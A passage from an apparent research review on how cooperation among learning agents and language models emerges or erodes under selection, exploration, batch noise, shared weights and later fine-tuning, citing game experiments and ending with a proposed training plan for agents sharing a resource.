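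Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in a market that fined wrong answers, and from 38 to 67 per cent in the neutral control. The rise in the control was not statistically significant with ten runs, but rewriting alone could account for about half of the rise in the market. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with selection than without it. A comparable control for Vallinder and Hughes's experiment would be to pick the six survivors at random and check whether donations still increased.

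Another of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets charged agents for each word fragment they produced and ignored whether their answers were right. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The agents did not know the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have planned this. Cooperation could disappear in the same way if it depends on long reasoning. An agent that checks a partner's record before deciding whether to help uses more computation than one that always defects, so a market that rewards agents for using less computation might remove reciprocity without rewarding defection itself. CoopEval would not detect this, because its simulation spread models based only on the points they earned in the game.

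### What group competition does to behaviour towards outsiders

In Efferson and colleagues' combined model, agents evolved to cooperate with members of their own group but not with outsiders. They opened generously with insiders and returned more than they received, but they gave outsiders small opening gifts and returned less. This was partly because dealings with outsiders had little effect on success, so selection on that behaviour was weak. The researchers found the same pattern among Ngenika and Perepka people in Papua New Guinea who played a one-shot version of the game.

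Rivalry can also reward harming outsiders, depending on how groups are scored. Suppose two groups compete, and the developer copies the one with the higher total. In the running example, an agent that cooperates with a member of the rival group loses 1 point and gives the rival 3, so its own group's lead shrinks by 4. If the agent could instead give up 1 point to destroy 3 of the rival's, the lead would grow by 2, as much as from cooperating with a teammate. Mutual cooperation between the groups would leave the lead unchanged, so even reliable reciprocity between them would give neither group an advantage.

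When there are many groups, a group gains less from harming one rival because the harm also helps all the others. A developer can remove the incentive to harm rivals by copying every group whose total exceeds a fixed score. Destroying a rival's points then lowers the group's own total by 1 and gains it nothing, while mutual cooperation with outsiders adds 2 for each member involved. Helping outsiders who never reciprocate still lowers the group's total, so agents would have reason to cooperate only with outsiders who cooperate in return.

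## Exploration, sampling noise and shared weights

Changes to how agents learn can make cooperation appear or disappear, even when the payoffs and the way a developer selects agents stay the same. The choices that matter here are how often agents explore, how much experience they average before each update, and whether they share a network.

### Cooperation that depends on rare exploration

Suppose two Q-learners without memory play the one-shot donation game over and over. With probability ε each picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the higher estimate. Defecting always earns 1 more, so you would expect both to learn to defect. Geng and colleagues show that the pair can instead settle where both actions look equally good, and cooperate most of the time, if

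ε < 1 − √(c/b).

The limit is 0.42 in the running example. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) had derived the same limit for an equivalent game in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. They attribute the cooperation to a cycle.

1. Both agents prefer cooperation. Now and then one defects at random and earns 3, so its estimate for defection slowly rises until it passes the estimate for cooperation.
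2. That agent starts to defect. Its partner now loses 1 whenever it cooperates, and soon defects too.
3. Mutual defection pays 0, and the agents' estimates for defection fall quickly because they defect in nearly every round. They rarely try cooperation, so its estimate stays close to what mutual cooperation used to pay.
4. Defection soon looks worse than cooperation, and both agents go back to cooperating at almost the same time.

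With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, both estimates stay around 1.85. The estimate for defection falls about 32 times as fast in the third step as it rises in the first, so the defecting phases are very short. The table gives the long-run result for several exploration rates, calculated with Geng and colleagues' formula for pairs that start with the same high estimates.

| Exploration rate ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
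|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time in which agents prefer cooperation** | 99.7% | 97% | 85% | 67% | 0% |
| **Rounds in which an agent cooperates** | 99% | 92% | 74% | 60% | 22% |

Above the threshold, agents cooperate only when they explore. Below it, pairs that start with low estimates can still end up defecting. The formula also assumes very small learning steps, but Banchio and Mantegazza, who use their own version of the formula, found that simulated Q-learners cooperated in irregular cycles, about as often as that version predicts.

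This is consistent with Waltman and Kaymak's proof that learners defect if their exploration rate doesn't depend on their estimates, because that proof sets the learning rate α to 1. At that rate, one round with a defector is enough to wipe out a high estimate for cooperation. With a small α, it takes many such rounds.

This result could mislead anyone measuring cooperation. At ε = 0.1 the agents cooperate in 92 per cent of rounds, and more training with the same settings keeps them there. Yet an agent that defected would earn exactly 1 more in any round, and its partner could not retaliate because it has no memory. If a developer froze one of these agents, it would almost certainly be an unconditional cooperator, and a newcomer could earn 3 every round by defecting against it. The discount factor doesn't appear in the threshold, so concern for the future plays no part in the cooperation.

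Raising ε above the threshold exposes this false equilibrium. So does updating both estimates after every round, using the payoff that the other action would have earned against the partner's actual move. In the donation game, defection always earns 1 more than cooperation against the same move, so the estimates move 1 apart and both agents defect. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that learners who update all their actions at the same rate learn the dominant action, the one that is best whatever the others do. A developer who gives agents this extra feedback to speed up learning could therefore end cooperation that had looked well established.

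### Untested deviations in learned pricing

Agents with memory can fall into a similar trap, even though they could retaliate. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues. They then switched learning off and calculated each agent's exact best response to its partner.

The agents showed the familiar signs of punishment, as the rival usually cut its price too after a forced price cut, and undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But a longer plan that took the rival's reactions into account would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. All pairs except one fail Geng and colleagues' stability test, because at least one agent in each could have gained from such a plan.

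The agents never found these better plans. As exploration faded, they kept returning to the same few price combinations, and their estimates for the rest stayed near the starting values or relied on a handful of trials. Their reactions were also not specific to undercutting, since in 960 pairs the rival cut its price after a forced price rise. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents from different runs, the excess of prices over the competitive level shrank by 80 per cent.

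This strengthens the argument that poor exploration sustains collusive prices, though it doesn't make the retaliation meaningless. A single undercut was unprofitable for most agents, and few learners would find the best plan identified by exact calculation. In five pairs that trained until their policies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, the average gain was also smaller, at 10.4 per cent. Five pairs are too few to say whether longer training would close the gap.

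### Noise from small batches

The batch size is the number of observations an agent collects between updates. Theorists often assume it is infinite, which removes chance from the updates. In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), learners with finite batches keep fluctuating around the policy this simplified theory predicts. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) applies the same approach to the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

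In the donation game, suppose the partner cooperates half the time and an agent compares its average payoffs from cooperating and defecting. Defection is better by 1 on average. If the agent has tried each action four times, cooperation will look better about one time in seven, because the partner happened to cooperate more often in the rounds when the agent did. With 64 trials of each action, this happens less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

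Such errors matter most when cooperation and defection are both stable, because a run of lucky or unlucky samples can carry agents from one to the other. Small batches make both moves more likely. Geng and colleagues work out which is more frequent in a one-shot Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. When exploration is rare, the rate of leaving each state falls exponentially with B/α, the batch size divided by the learning rate, times a factor that depends on the payoffs:

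- from cooperation, (R − T)²/(T − P)², which is 4 here;
- from defection, (P − S)²/(R − S)², which is 1/16 here.

The top of each fraction measures how much an agent loses by switching alone, and the bottom measures how much the payoff of the rarely tried action varies. Among defectors, an agent that tries cooperation usually gets 0, but it gets 4 if its partner happens to explore in the same round. A few such coincidences in a small batch make cooperation look attractive. Among cooperators, an agent that tries defection gets 2 or 1, well below the 4 it gets from cooperating. This difference strongly favors cooperation. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents that started out defecting switched to cooperation quickly with small batches and kept defecting with large ones.

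Cooperation has this advantage whenever R + S exceeds T + P, but other payoffs can reverse it. If T were 3.8 and P were 2, the factors would be about 0.012 for leaving cooperation and 0.25 for leaving defection, so noise would mostly push agents into defection. Larger batches would not correct this in the long run, because they make both moves rarer but have a stronger effect on the move out of the more robust state. In the one-shot donation game, only defection is stable, and noise can interrupt it only temporarily.

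Geng and colleagues give no such formula for the repeated donation game, but the value gaps from the stability test are a rough guide. In their simulations, with b = 5 and γ = 0.999, an agent playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift loses about 3 by defecting once, while an agent among constant defectors loses 1 by cooperating once. This may be partly why noise moved those learners from defection to cooperation. In the running example with γ = 0.9, the corresponding losses are 0.8 and 1, so small batches might help much less.

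Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, also studied learners that remember one round. They found that noise in learning, patience, low exploration and a small learning rate all help cooperation. A small learning rate dampens noise, as a large batch does, so more noise is evidently not always better. Agents need enough noise to escape defection but not so much that they abandon cooperation. One could start with small batches and enlarge them once agents cooperate, although none of these experiments tested this.

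### Why copies of one network still defect

Under parameter sharing, many agents run on one network, and each agent's experience updates the shared weights. The simplest case is self-play against the current copy. This does not necessarily lead to cooperation in the donation game, even though any change in the weights changes both copies, and two cooperators earn 2 each while two defectors earn nothing.

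Copies that share weights would learn to cooperate if the learner calculated how its payoff changes when both copies change together. If both cooperate with probability x, each copy's expected payoff is (b − c)x, which rises with x. But standard policy-gradient methods credit each action with the reward of the agent that performed it. The table compares the average reward that follows each action under two ways of giving credit, assuming each copy cooperates half the time and draws its action independently.

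| Reward credited to each act | After cooperating | After defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent's own payoff** | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| **The total for both copies** | 3 | 1 | +2 |

The first row gives −c, the same gradient as for two separate networks, because the partner cooperates equally often after either act. Both copies' updates push the shared weights in this direction and add up to −2c. Geng and colleagues likewise find that defection is better by exactly c when a Q-learner plays an independent copy of its own policy.

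Crediting both acts with the summed reward described earlier gives each copy a gradient of b − c and turns the update towards cooperation. A developer has to choose this reward separately from sharing the weights. Piche and colleagues trained language models in self-play on individual rewards, and the models became greedy even though they shared all their weights with their partners.

Shared weights alone therefore do not make a learner treat its copy's choice as its own, but correlated choices can. If both copies used the same random draw, an agent would experience only mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 0, so even its own payoff would favour cooperation. The correlation only has to exceed c/b, the same threshold as for a partner's reaction in repeated play.

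Bertrand and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of correlation, because its two players switch actions together. The correlation is weaker in the false equilibrium, where two separate learners switch preferred actions at nearly the same time and their outdated estimates mostly reflect rounds in which they acted alike. Ordinary policy-gradient self-play removes the correlation because each copy draws its own action.

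### One network for 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested parameter sharing on a much larger scale. They placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All agents shared one deep Q-network, but each received only its own average payoff. Each agent saw its own last move and its neighbours' last moves.

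Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector got 1 + D and a lone cooperator got −D. This is a donation game with c = D and b = 1 + D. Weng and Lee varied D, which they call payoff harshness, from 0.1 to 0.4, so b ranged from 11 times c down to 3.5 times c. The running example, where b is three times c, would be slightly harsher than anything they tested.

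The agents explored a lot at first and gradually less over 95,000 steps. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps, with 30 random seeds for each setting. Cooperation fell steadily as early exploration or payoff harshness increased. It also fell with more exploration in populations of up to 2,500 agents and with different optimisers, discount factors and memory sizes, so the effect of exploration is well established for this set-up.

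Weng and Lee attribute the loss of cooperation to the network's internal representations. They argue that one network cannot serve agents in different local situations and at different stages of learning, so its features for cooperation and defection become mixed up. At high exploration, they did find that these features were less distinct and that the gap between the estimated values of the two actions shrank towards zero. But the loss of cooperation could just as easily have caused both changes. They also ran three further tests meant to support their explanation.

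Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the harshness at which cooperation broke down first fell and then partly recovered, whereas with one network it only fell. However, the separate networks produced far less cooperation overall, so Weng and Lee had to define breakdown as cooperation below 15 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. Each network also learned from only a tenth of the agents. The test shows that separate networks are less sensitive to exploration, but it gives no reason to expect more cooperation from them.

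The network received the current level of exploration, its progress through training, or both as extra inputs. Each signal alone helped only in some conditions, and the exploration signal made things worse when exploration was high. With both signals, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. This is the best evidence that the agents had lacked useful information. The same moves by neighbours can mean different things early and late in training. But a simple table of values would lack that information too, so the result isn't evidence of a fault in the network's features.

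**Other topologies.** Cooperation declined in almost the same way on the lattice, on a modular network and on a random network with four neighbours per agent. It was low at every exploration level on a small-world network, which mixes local links with some long-range ones. Weng and Lee's abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, but only the small-world network did. They suggest that long-range links disrupt local coordination, but the random network also has many such links and sustained about as much cooperation as the lattice.

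Limited network capacity is unlikely to explain the decline in cooperation. An agent sees five moves, each either cooperation or defection, so there are only 32 situations. A table of 64 numbers could store the value of both actions in all of them, and the network had 96 hidden units. Larger networks cooperated more when exploration was low, but their cooperation fell to similar levels when exploration was high.

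A simpler explanation is that exploration weakens the incentive to cooperate. When neighbours often act at random, they respond less to what an agent does. An agent gains from cooperating only if this response is larger than about c/b, which rises from 0.09 to 0.29 over the range of harshness Weng and Lee tested. Agents may therefore learn to defect early, while their neighbours are still unpredictable, and keep defecting afterwards. This would account for the effects of both exploration and harshness. It could also explain why the added signals helped, since they let agents learn a different response for the later, more predictable stage. Weng and Lee rule out incentives because cooperation falls even when the payoffs are fixed, but the incentive to cooperate also depends on how neighbours respond, which can still change.

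It is also unclear how much of the measured defection came from the agents' learned values rather than random choice. The main evaluation allowed some randomness, at a temperature of 0.1. A further check was meant to remove it, but Weng and Lee report setting the temperature to 1, which makes choices more random under their formula. At that setting, an agent that values one action 0.25 above the other picks the lower-valued one 44 per cent of the time.

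Replacing the network with a shared table of 64 values would test their explanation directly. If cooperation still declined as exploration increased, the network's representations could not be the cause of the decline.

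## What later fine-tuning does to cooperation in language models

After a language model learns to predict text, it usually goes through several more stages of training, and its developer or a customer may train it again after release. Most of this training has nothing to do with social dilemmas, so any cooperation the model shows has to persist under a different training signal. Later training comes in three main kinds.

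- **Demonstrations.** In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- **Preferences and single-agent rewards.** The model learns to give answers that a judge prefers, or that pass a check such as having the right solution to a mathematics problem.
- **Rewards from games with other agents.** The model's reward depends on what other agents do.

Recent studies cover the first two kinds. The main evidence on the third is still Piche and colleagues' finding that models trained on individual rewards in games become greedy.

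### The memory curse

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of models before and after later training. It extends an earlier finding about memory from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which two or three copies of a model played the same game for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the agents that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and prompted them to seek high long-run rewards. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

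Seven released models were tested in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveller's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player can give money to a second player, the amount grows, and the second player decides whether to return some. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense.

Most models defected when they saw no history and cooperated most when they saw a few rounds. With longer histories, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 21 per cent when it saw 80. Some declines were slight, such as Mistral 7B's fall from 38 to 35 per cent in the Trust Game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

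This is odd in game theory, since an agent with a long memory can still play any strategy that requires remembering only one round. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the length of the record or its content reduced cooperation. In the Trust Game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the main cause was the record's content.

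Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B, with its weights unchanged, cooperated 100 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 7 per cent when it reasoned first.

### Seven models before and after fine-tuning

CoopShift examines whether later training strengthens the memory curse. Liu, Du and colleagues took seven open model families of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tested three checkpoints (saved versions) from each: the base model, the model after training on demonstrations, and the model after further preference or reward training. Copies of each of the 21 checkpoints played seven dilemmas at 84 payoff settings. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and the agents saw either the last two rounds or the last 40.

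Averaged over the six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after training on demonstrations and 10.9 at the final stage. Cooperation fell in two of the seven model families at the base stage and in all seven at both later stages. Most of the change had appeared after training on demonstrations, and the further 2.8 points at the final stage are within the uncertainty of a seven-family comparison. The 6.9-point difference between the first two stages is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to about 14 points.

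The overall level of cooperation changed much more. The table shows cooperation with 40 visible rounds, in per cent, from the most to the least favourable payoffs tested.

| Game | Base | After demonstrations | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 59.8 → 57.2 | 43.2 → 33.7 | 42.2 → 31.4 |
| **Common pool** | 68.0 → 65.6 | 31.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 19.5 |
| **Donation game, three players** | 54.3 → 54.3 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
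| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 80.6 → 70.2 | 51.9 → 42.3 | 46.0 → 33.8 |
| **Assurance** | 87.2 → 87.3 | 80.8 → 75.0 | 85.2 → 76.4 |
| **Traveller's Dilemma (size of claim)** | 39.6 → 37.9 | 67.2 → 67.4 | 62.6 → 60.4 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player makes a sacrifice. The Assurance game resembles Stag Hunt, since joining a project benefits a player only if enough others join.

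Across the first five games, base models cooperated about 68 per cent of the time and final-stage models about 38 per cent. The stronger response to history accounts for only about 10 points of this 30-point gap, so most of the gap must already exist when agents see just two rounds.

### Did the base models respond to incentives?

The base models' cooperation barely changed with the payoffs. In the donation game, they cooperated 54 per cent of the time whether an act gave the others 2.4 times its cost or 1.1 times. Some of their apparent cooperation may therefore be insensitivity to the payoffs, so fine-tuning may erode cooperation less than it appears to.

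The results for each family support this suspicion in the public goods game. The table gives contribution rates averaged over all payoffs, with 40 visible rounds.

| Family | Base | After demonstrations | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM2** | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| **DeepSeekMath** | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| **Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3** | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| **Mistral / Zephyr** | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| **InternLM2** | 37% | 39% | 46% |
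| **Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade** | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| **OLMo 3** | 10% | 7% | 13% |

The first three base models contributed almost every time, whether a contributor got back 80 or 40 per cent of each unit contributed. These three families account for the whole decline in the average. In the other four families, contributions rose from 28 per cent in the base models to 38 per cent after training on demonstrations and 47 per cent at the final stage.

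SmolLM2's base model also chose the cooperative action at least 99 per cent of the time in the common pool, Volunteer's Dilemma and Assurance games. But in the Traveller's Dilemma it made claims near the bottom of the range, which is the uncooperative end. A bias towards a particular label or position in the list could produce this pattern. Comparing runs with the options in different orders would test that.

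The memory curse is a drop in cooperation when a model sees more of the game's history. A model that nearly always picks the same action cannot respond much to a longer history, so almost any fine-tuning that makes it respond to the game will appear to strengthen the curse. Among the base models, only InternLM2 and Qwen3 cooperated clearly less with more history, by 7.6 and 6.0 points respectively. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the drop shrank to 2.3 points in InternLM2 and grew to 10.9 in the Qwen3 family.

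Indifference doesn't explain everything, though. In the common pool game, average cooperation was lower at the final stage than at the base stage in every family. Some base models also responded to payoffs. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83 per cent of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff a little and 30 per cent when it reduced it a lot, a larger change than at either later stage. Whatever the cause of the base models' cooperation, their partners benefited from it. In the public goods and donation games, groups of fine-tuned models earned less on average than groups of base models.

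### Giving different checkpoints the same past

In self-play, each checkpoint generates its own history of play, so a difference in behaviour can come from the model or from the partners it met. Liu, Du and colleagues therefore gave the checkpoints identical invented records and asked for a single decision. They used two versions of the prompt, one that described this as the last round and another that gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked the model to earn many points over the long run.

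An agent that follows incentives should cooperate more when the game may continue. In the common pool game, a prompt saying the game might continue raised cooperation by 6 points in base models, 14 points after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 25 points at the final stage of fine-tuning. In the public goods, donation and trust games, the base models' average response was less than 1 point.

The fine-tuned models did not consistently respond to incentives as expected. At the final stage, the continuing prompt lowered contributions to the public good by 4 points, though the effect varied widely across model families. The prompt also lowered claims in the Traveller's Dilemma at every stage, with the largest drop at the final one.

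A second test either showed models real records from earlier public goods games or hid them. When the prompt said the game would continue, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in models fine-tuned on demonstrations and by 22 points in models from the final stage of training. When the prompt said it was the last round, the drops were 16 and 12 points, respectively. Withholding a contribution in the last round pays the same extra amount whatever happened before, so the models must have been reacting to past behaviour as well as to future consequences. The test did not include base models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning created that reaction.

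Together, these tests suggest that fine-tuning often makes models react more strongly to payoffs, instructions and past behaviour instead of following fixed habits. Among copies of the same model, those reactions usually lead to less cooperation, but the tests don't show that fine-tuning erodes cooperation in general.

### Demonstrations that raise cooperation

The content of the demonstrations also matters. Liu, Li and colleagues selected examples of reasoning from the public goods game that paid attention to long-term consequences, then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on them. The table shows cooperation with 80 visible rounds.

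| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods (used in training)** | 50% | 100% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85% | 100% |
| **Trust Game** | 35% | 100% |
| **Traveller's Dilemma** | 17% | 96% |

Cooperation spread to three games that were not in the training data, and scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. Cooperation was less reliable in the Traveller's Dilemma, where claims fell to low levels in 12 to 25 per cent of runs at some history lengths.

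Liu, Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. They selected examples by the reasoning and ignored the final action, but 98 per cent of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. A control group of cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help separate the two explanations. The fine-tuned model also played only against copies of itself, and an unconditional cooperator would show the same near-total cooperation in self-play.

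### Preferences, instructions, mathematics and code

Preference training had no consistent effect in CoopShift. It raised contributions to the public good from 54 to 89 per cent in the Mistral family and lowered them from 38 to 30 per cent in Tülu 3. In both cases the method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The effect also depended on whether the game was repeated. In one-shot public goods games, final-stage models contributed 9 points more than models trained only on demonstrations, but in repeated play they contributed 1 point less. The reversal was clearest in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the difference went from 3 points more to 7 points less, and all seven families shifted in the same direction. A developer who tested only one-shot games could conclude that preference training had increased cooperation.

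Liu, Du and colleagues could follow a longer sequence of training in one family, Nemotron-Cascade. Each row below adds one stage to the row above it. The figures are average cooperation rates in the six two-action games, played with a slightly different set of payoffs.

| Training added | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Effect of longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None (base)** | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
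| **Demonstrations** | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| **Human preferences** | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| **Following instructions** | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| **Mathematics** | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| **Programming** | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| **Software repair** | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Every stage after training on demonstrations used reinforcement learning. Rewards for following instructions undid the decline in cooperation from preference training, and rewards for mathematics and code then changed cooperation only slightly. With 40 visible rounds, the last checkpoint cooperated about as often as the base model. In the five games that Liu, Du and colleagues used to measure payoff responses, its cooperation fell by 12.8 points as the payoffs worsened, compared with 5.3 for the base model. These estimates vary a lot between runs, but they suggest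 that a model can become more responsive to incentives without cooperating less overall.

In DeepSeekMath, by contrast, a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematical problems cut contributions to the public good from 36 to 4 per cent and restraint in the common pool game from 59 to 22 per cent. Single-agent rewards can therefore leave cooperation almost unchanged in one model and remove most of it in another. The two families differ in their base models, demonstrations and order of training, so the comparison does not explain the gap.

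### Free-riding by reasoning models

Other evidence links training in reasoning to defection. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed seven copies of a model in a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

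Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's early reasoning models gave less, averaging 5.4 tokens for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. Their agents gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 and 51 per cent of decisions, respectively. In its explanations, o1-mini often described free-riding as the best way to maximise its own payoff.

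This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini may also differ in size, data and other stages of training. Within o3-mini, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the high-effort result comes from a single run. The experiments date from early 2025, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

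### Comparisons across companies and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. The cooperation games usually had ten rounds, and the agents knew the number of rounds and saw the full history. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

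Cooperation rose in some newer models and fell in others. Google's Flash models went from cooperating 8 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent with Gemini 3. OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time. Successive models differ in many ways, so these changes cannot be attributed to any one kind of training. Still, a customer who upgrades a model cannot assume that the new one will cooperate at the same rate.

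A model's average cooperation rate can also hide differences between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the last, as expected of an agent that cooperates only while its partner can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reached a more uniform conclusion. It repeated an earlier benchmark with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies on request and turned them into code. These programs, rather than the models themselves, then played prisoner's dilemmas of 1,000 rounds. Attitudes that earned more were more likely to spread through a simulated population of 12 agents, until one attitude had taken over.

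When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a cooperative bias persists in newer models. But a third of the strategies were prompted to be cooperative, and selection favoured them because they earned more. With GPT-5.4 Mini's default prompt, aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as cooperative ones. Theory predicts roughly this result when reciprocating programs meet for 1,000 rounds, and it does not show which attitude a model would adopt if nobody specified one.

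The advantage also depended on accurate play. When one move in ten flipped at random, aggression won more often in all 12 combinations. If two thirds of the population also started out aggressive, aggression won 52 to 77 per cent of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they ask a model to do. Some ask for a cooperative program, which tests whether the model can write one that earns well, while others ask for a move, which also tests whether the model will choose to cooperate. All six recent models defected in CoopEval's one-shot games, where the aim was to maximise points, but a model that defects there could still write an excellent reciprocating strategy.

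A model's partners matter just as much. Affonso's frontier models met only fixed strategies, while the cheaper models also met one another, so the models at the two ends of his ranking faced different opponents. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, but their opponents played at random. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested models against 240 classical strategies and found the models cooperative, forgiving and ready to retaliate. We can't predict from either result how two copies of a model will treat each other for hundreds of rounds.

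A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Suppose two copies follow these rates and both start by cooperating. Their cooperation rate falls to about 59 per cent by round ten and eventually settles at

0.045 / (1 − 0.928 + 0.045) = 0.38.

Occasional defections provoke long runs of retaliation. Over a ten-round game, the copies would cooperate about 76 per cent of the time on average, roughly twice as often as in a very long game. Real copies may behave differently, because the two rates come from games against fixed strategies. Still, a model could look cooperative in a short test and uncooperative in a long one without any change in its weights.

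The effect of reasoning also depends on the comparison. Affonso found that a thinking mode made little difference, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating 28.5 per cent of the time without it and 26.5 per cent with it. His models gave visible reasons for their choices even without the thinking mode, so he was comparing two amounts of reasoning. Liu, Li and colleagues removed written reasoning altogether and found large differences in some games.

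### Cooperation that developers train in

None of these studies trained cooperation into a language model and then fine-tuned the same model on something else. Liu, Li and colleagues stopped after teaching Mistral 7B to cooperate. Piche and colleagues tested their Advantage Alignment agents without first giving them unrelated training. Nemotron-Cascade went through several further training stages, but its cooperation was a by-product of training for other purposes.

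CoopShift's cooperation rates come from games in which every player is the same checkpoint, so they are weak evidence about learned reciprocity. As with tit-for-tat, further training could remove a model's tendency to retaliate while copies of the model kept cooperating with one another, and the cooperation rates would not reveal that loss.

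## Training and testing a population so that cooperation survives further updates

Suppose a developer trains 100 AI agents that will share a limited resource, then hands them to different customers, who fine-tune them separately. Willis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which assistants working for different users send requests to one online service, and the service slows down for everyone when too many of them use it heavily. The developer controls training only until release. After that, customers will probably reward each agent for its own results, and nobody will train the 100 agents together again.

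The common pool game from the same study can model the resource. In each round, an overuser takes twice as much of the stock as a restrained agent, and the remainder regrows. If everyone is restrained, the stock stays full. In a group of 100, one agent that always overuses lowers the stock by only 1 per cent, so in the long run it gets 98 per cent more than it would with restraint. In a group of five it gets 25 per cent more, and in a group of four it gets 11 per cent less. The developer could therefore split the resource into 25 quotas, each shared by four agents. This would make constant overuse unprofitable, but an agent could still gain by overusing occasionally when the stock is full, so the other members would still need to react.

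### Choices during training

The table gives one possible plan and the basis for each choice.

| Choice | Setting | Protects against | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | Each agent keeps 90% of its own reward and passes 10% to its group | Cooperation that depends entirely on shared rewards | Derived for two players; conjecture for groups |
| **Episode length** | Random ending after 50 rounds on average, with the round number hidden | Defection that spreads back from a known last round | Theory, with some support from experiments |
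| **Partners** | An unlabelled mix of learners, older copies, fixed strategies and trained exploiters | Habits that work only among copies | Experiments in small games |
| **Visibility** | Agents see each group member's recent use, taken from the service's own log | Untraceable overuse and false accusations | Theory; the use of logs is conjecture |
| **Selection** | Copy every group whose total passes a fixed mark | Spreading the best free-rider, or rewarding harm to other groups | Theory |
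| **Exploration** | A few per cent of random actions throughout | Cooperation that lasts only because agents rarely try defecting | Theory and simulation |

Fully shared rewards would make restraint easier to learn, but this help would end as soon as customers began their own training. In the donation game, sharing 10 per cent of rewards lowers how strongly a partner must react for cooperation to be worthwhile, from one third to about 0.23. The developer can use sharing to help agents discover reciprocity, but should keep training until their reactions exceed one third, the threshold without sharing.

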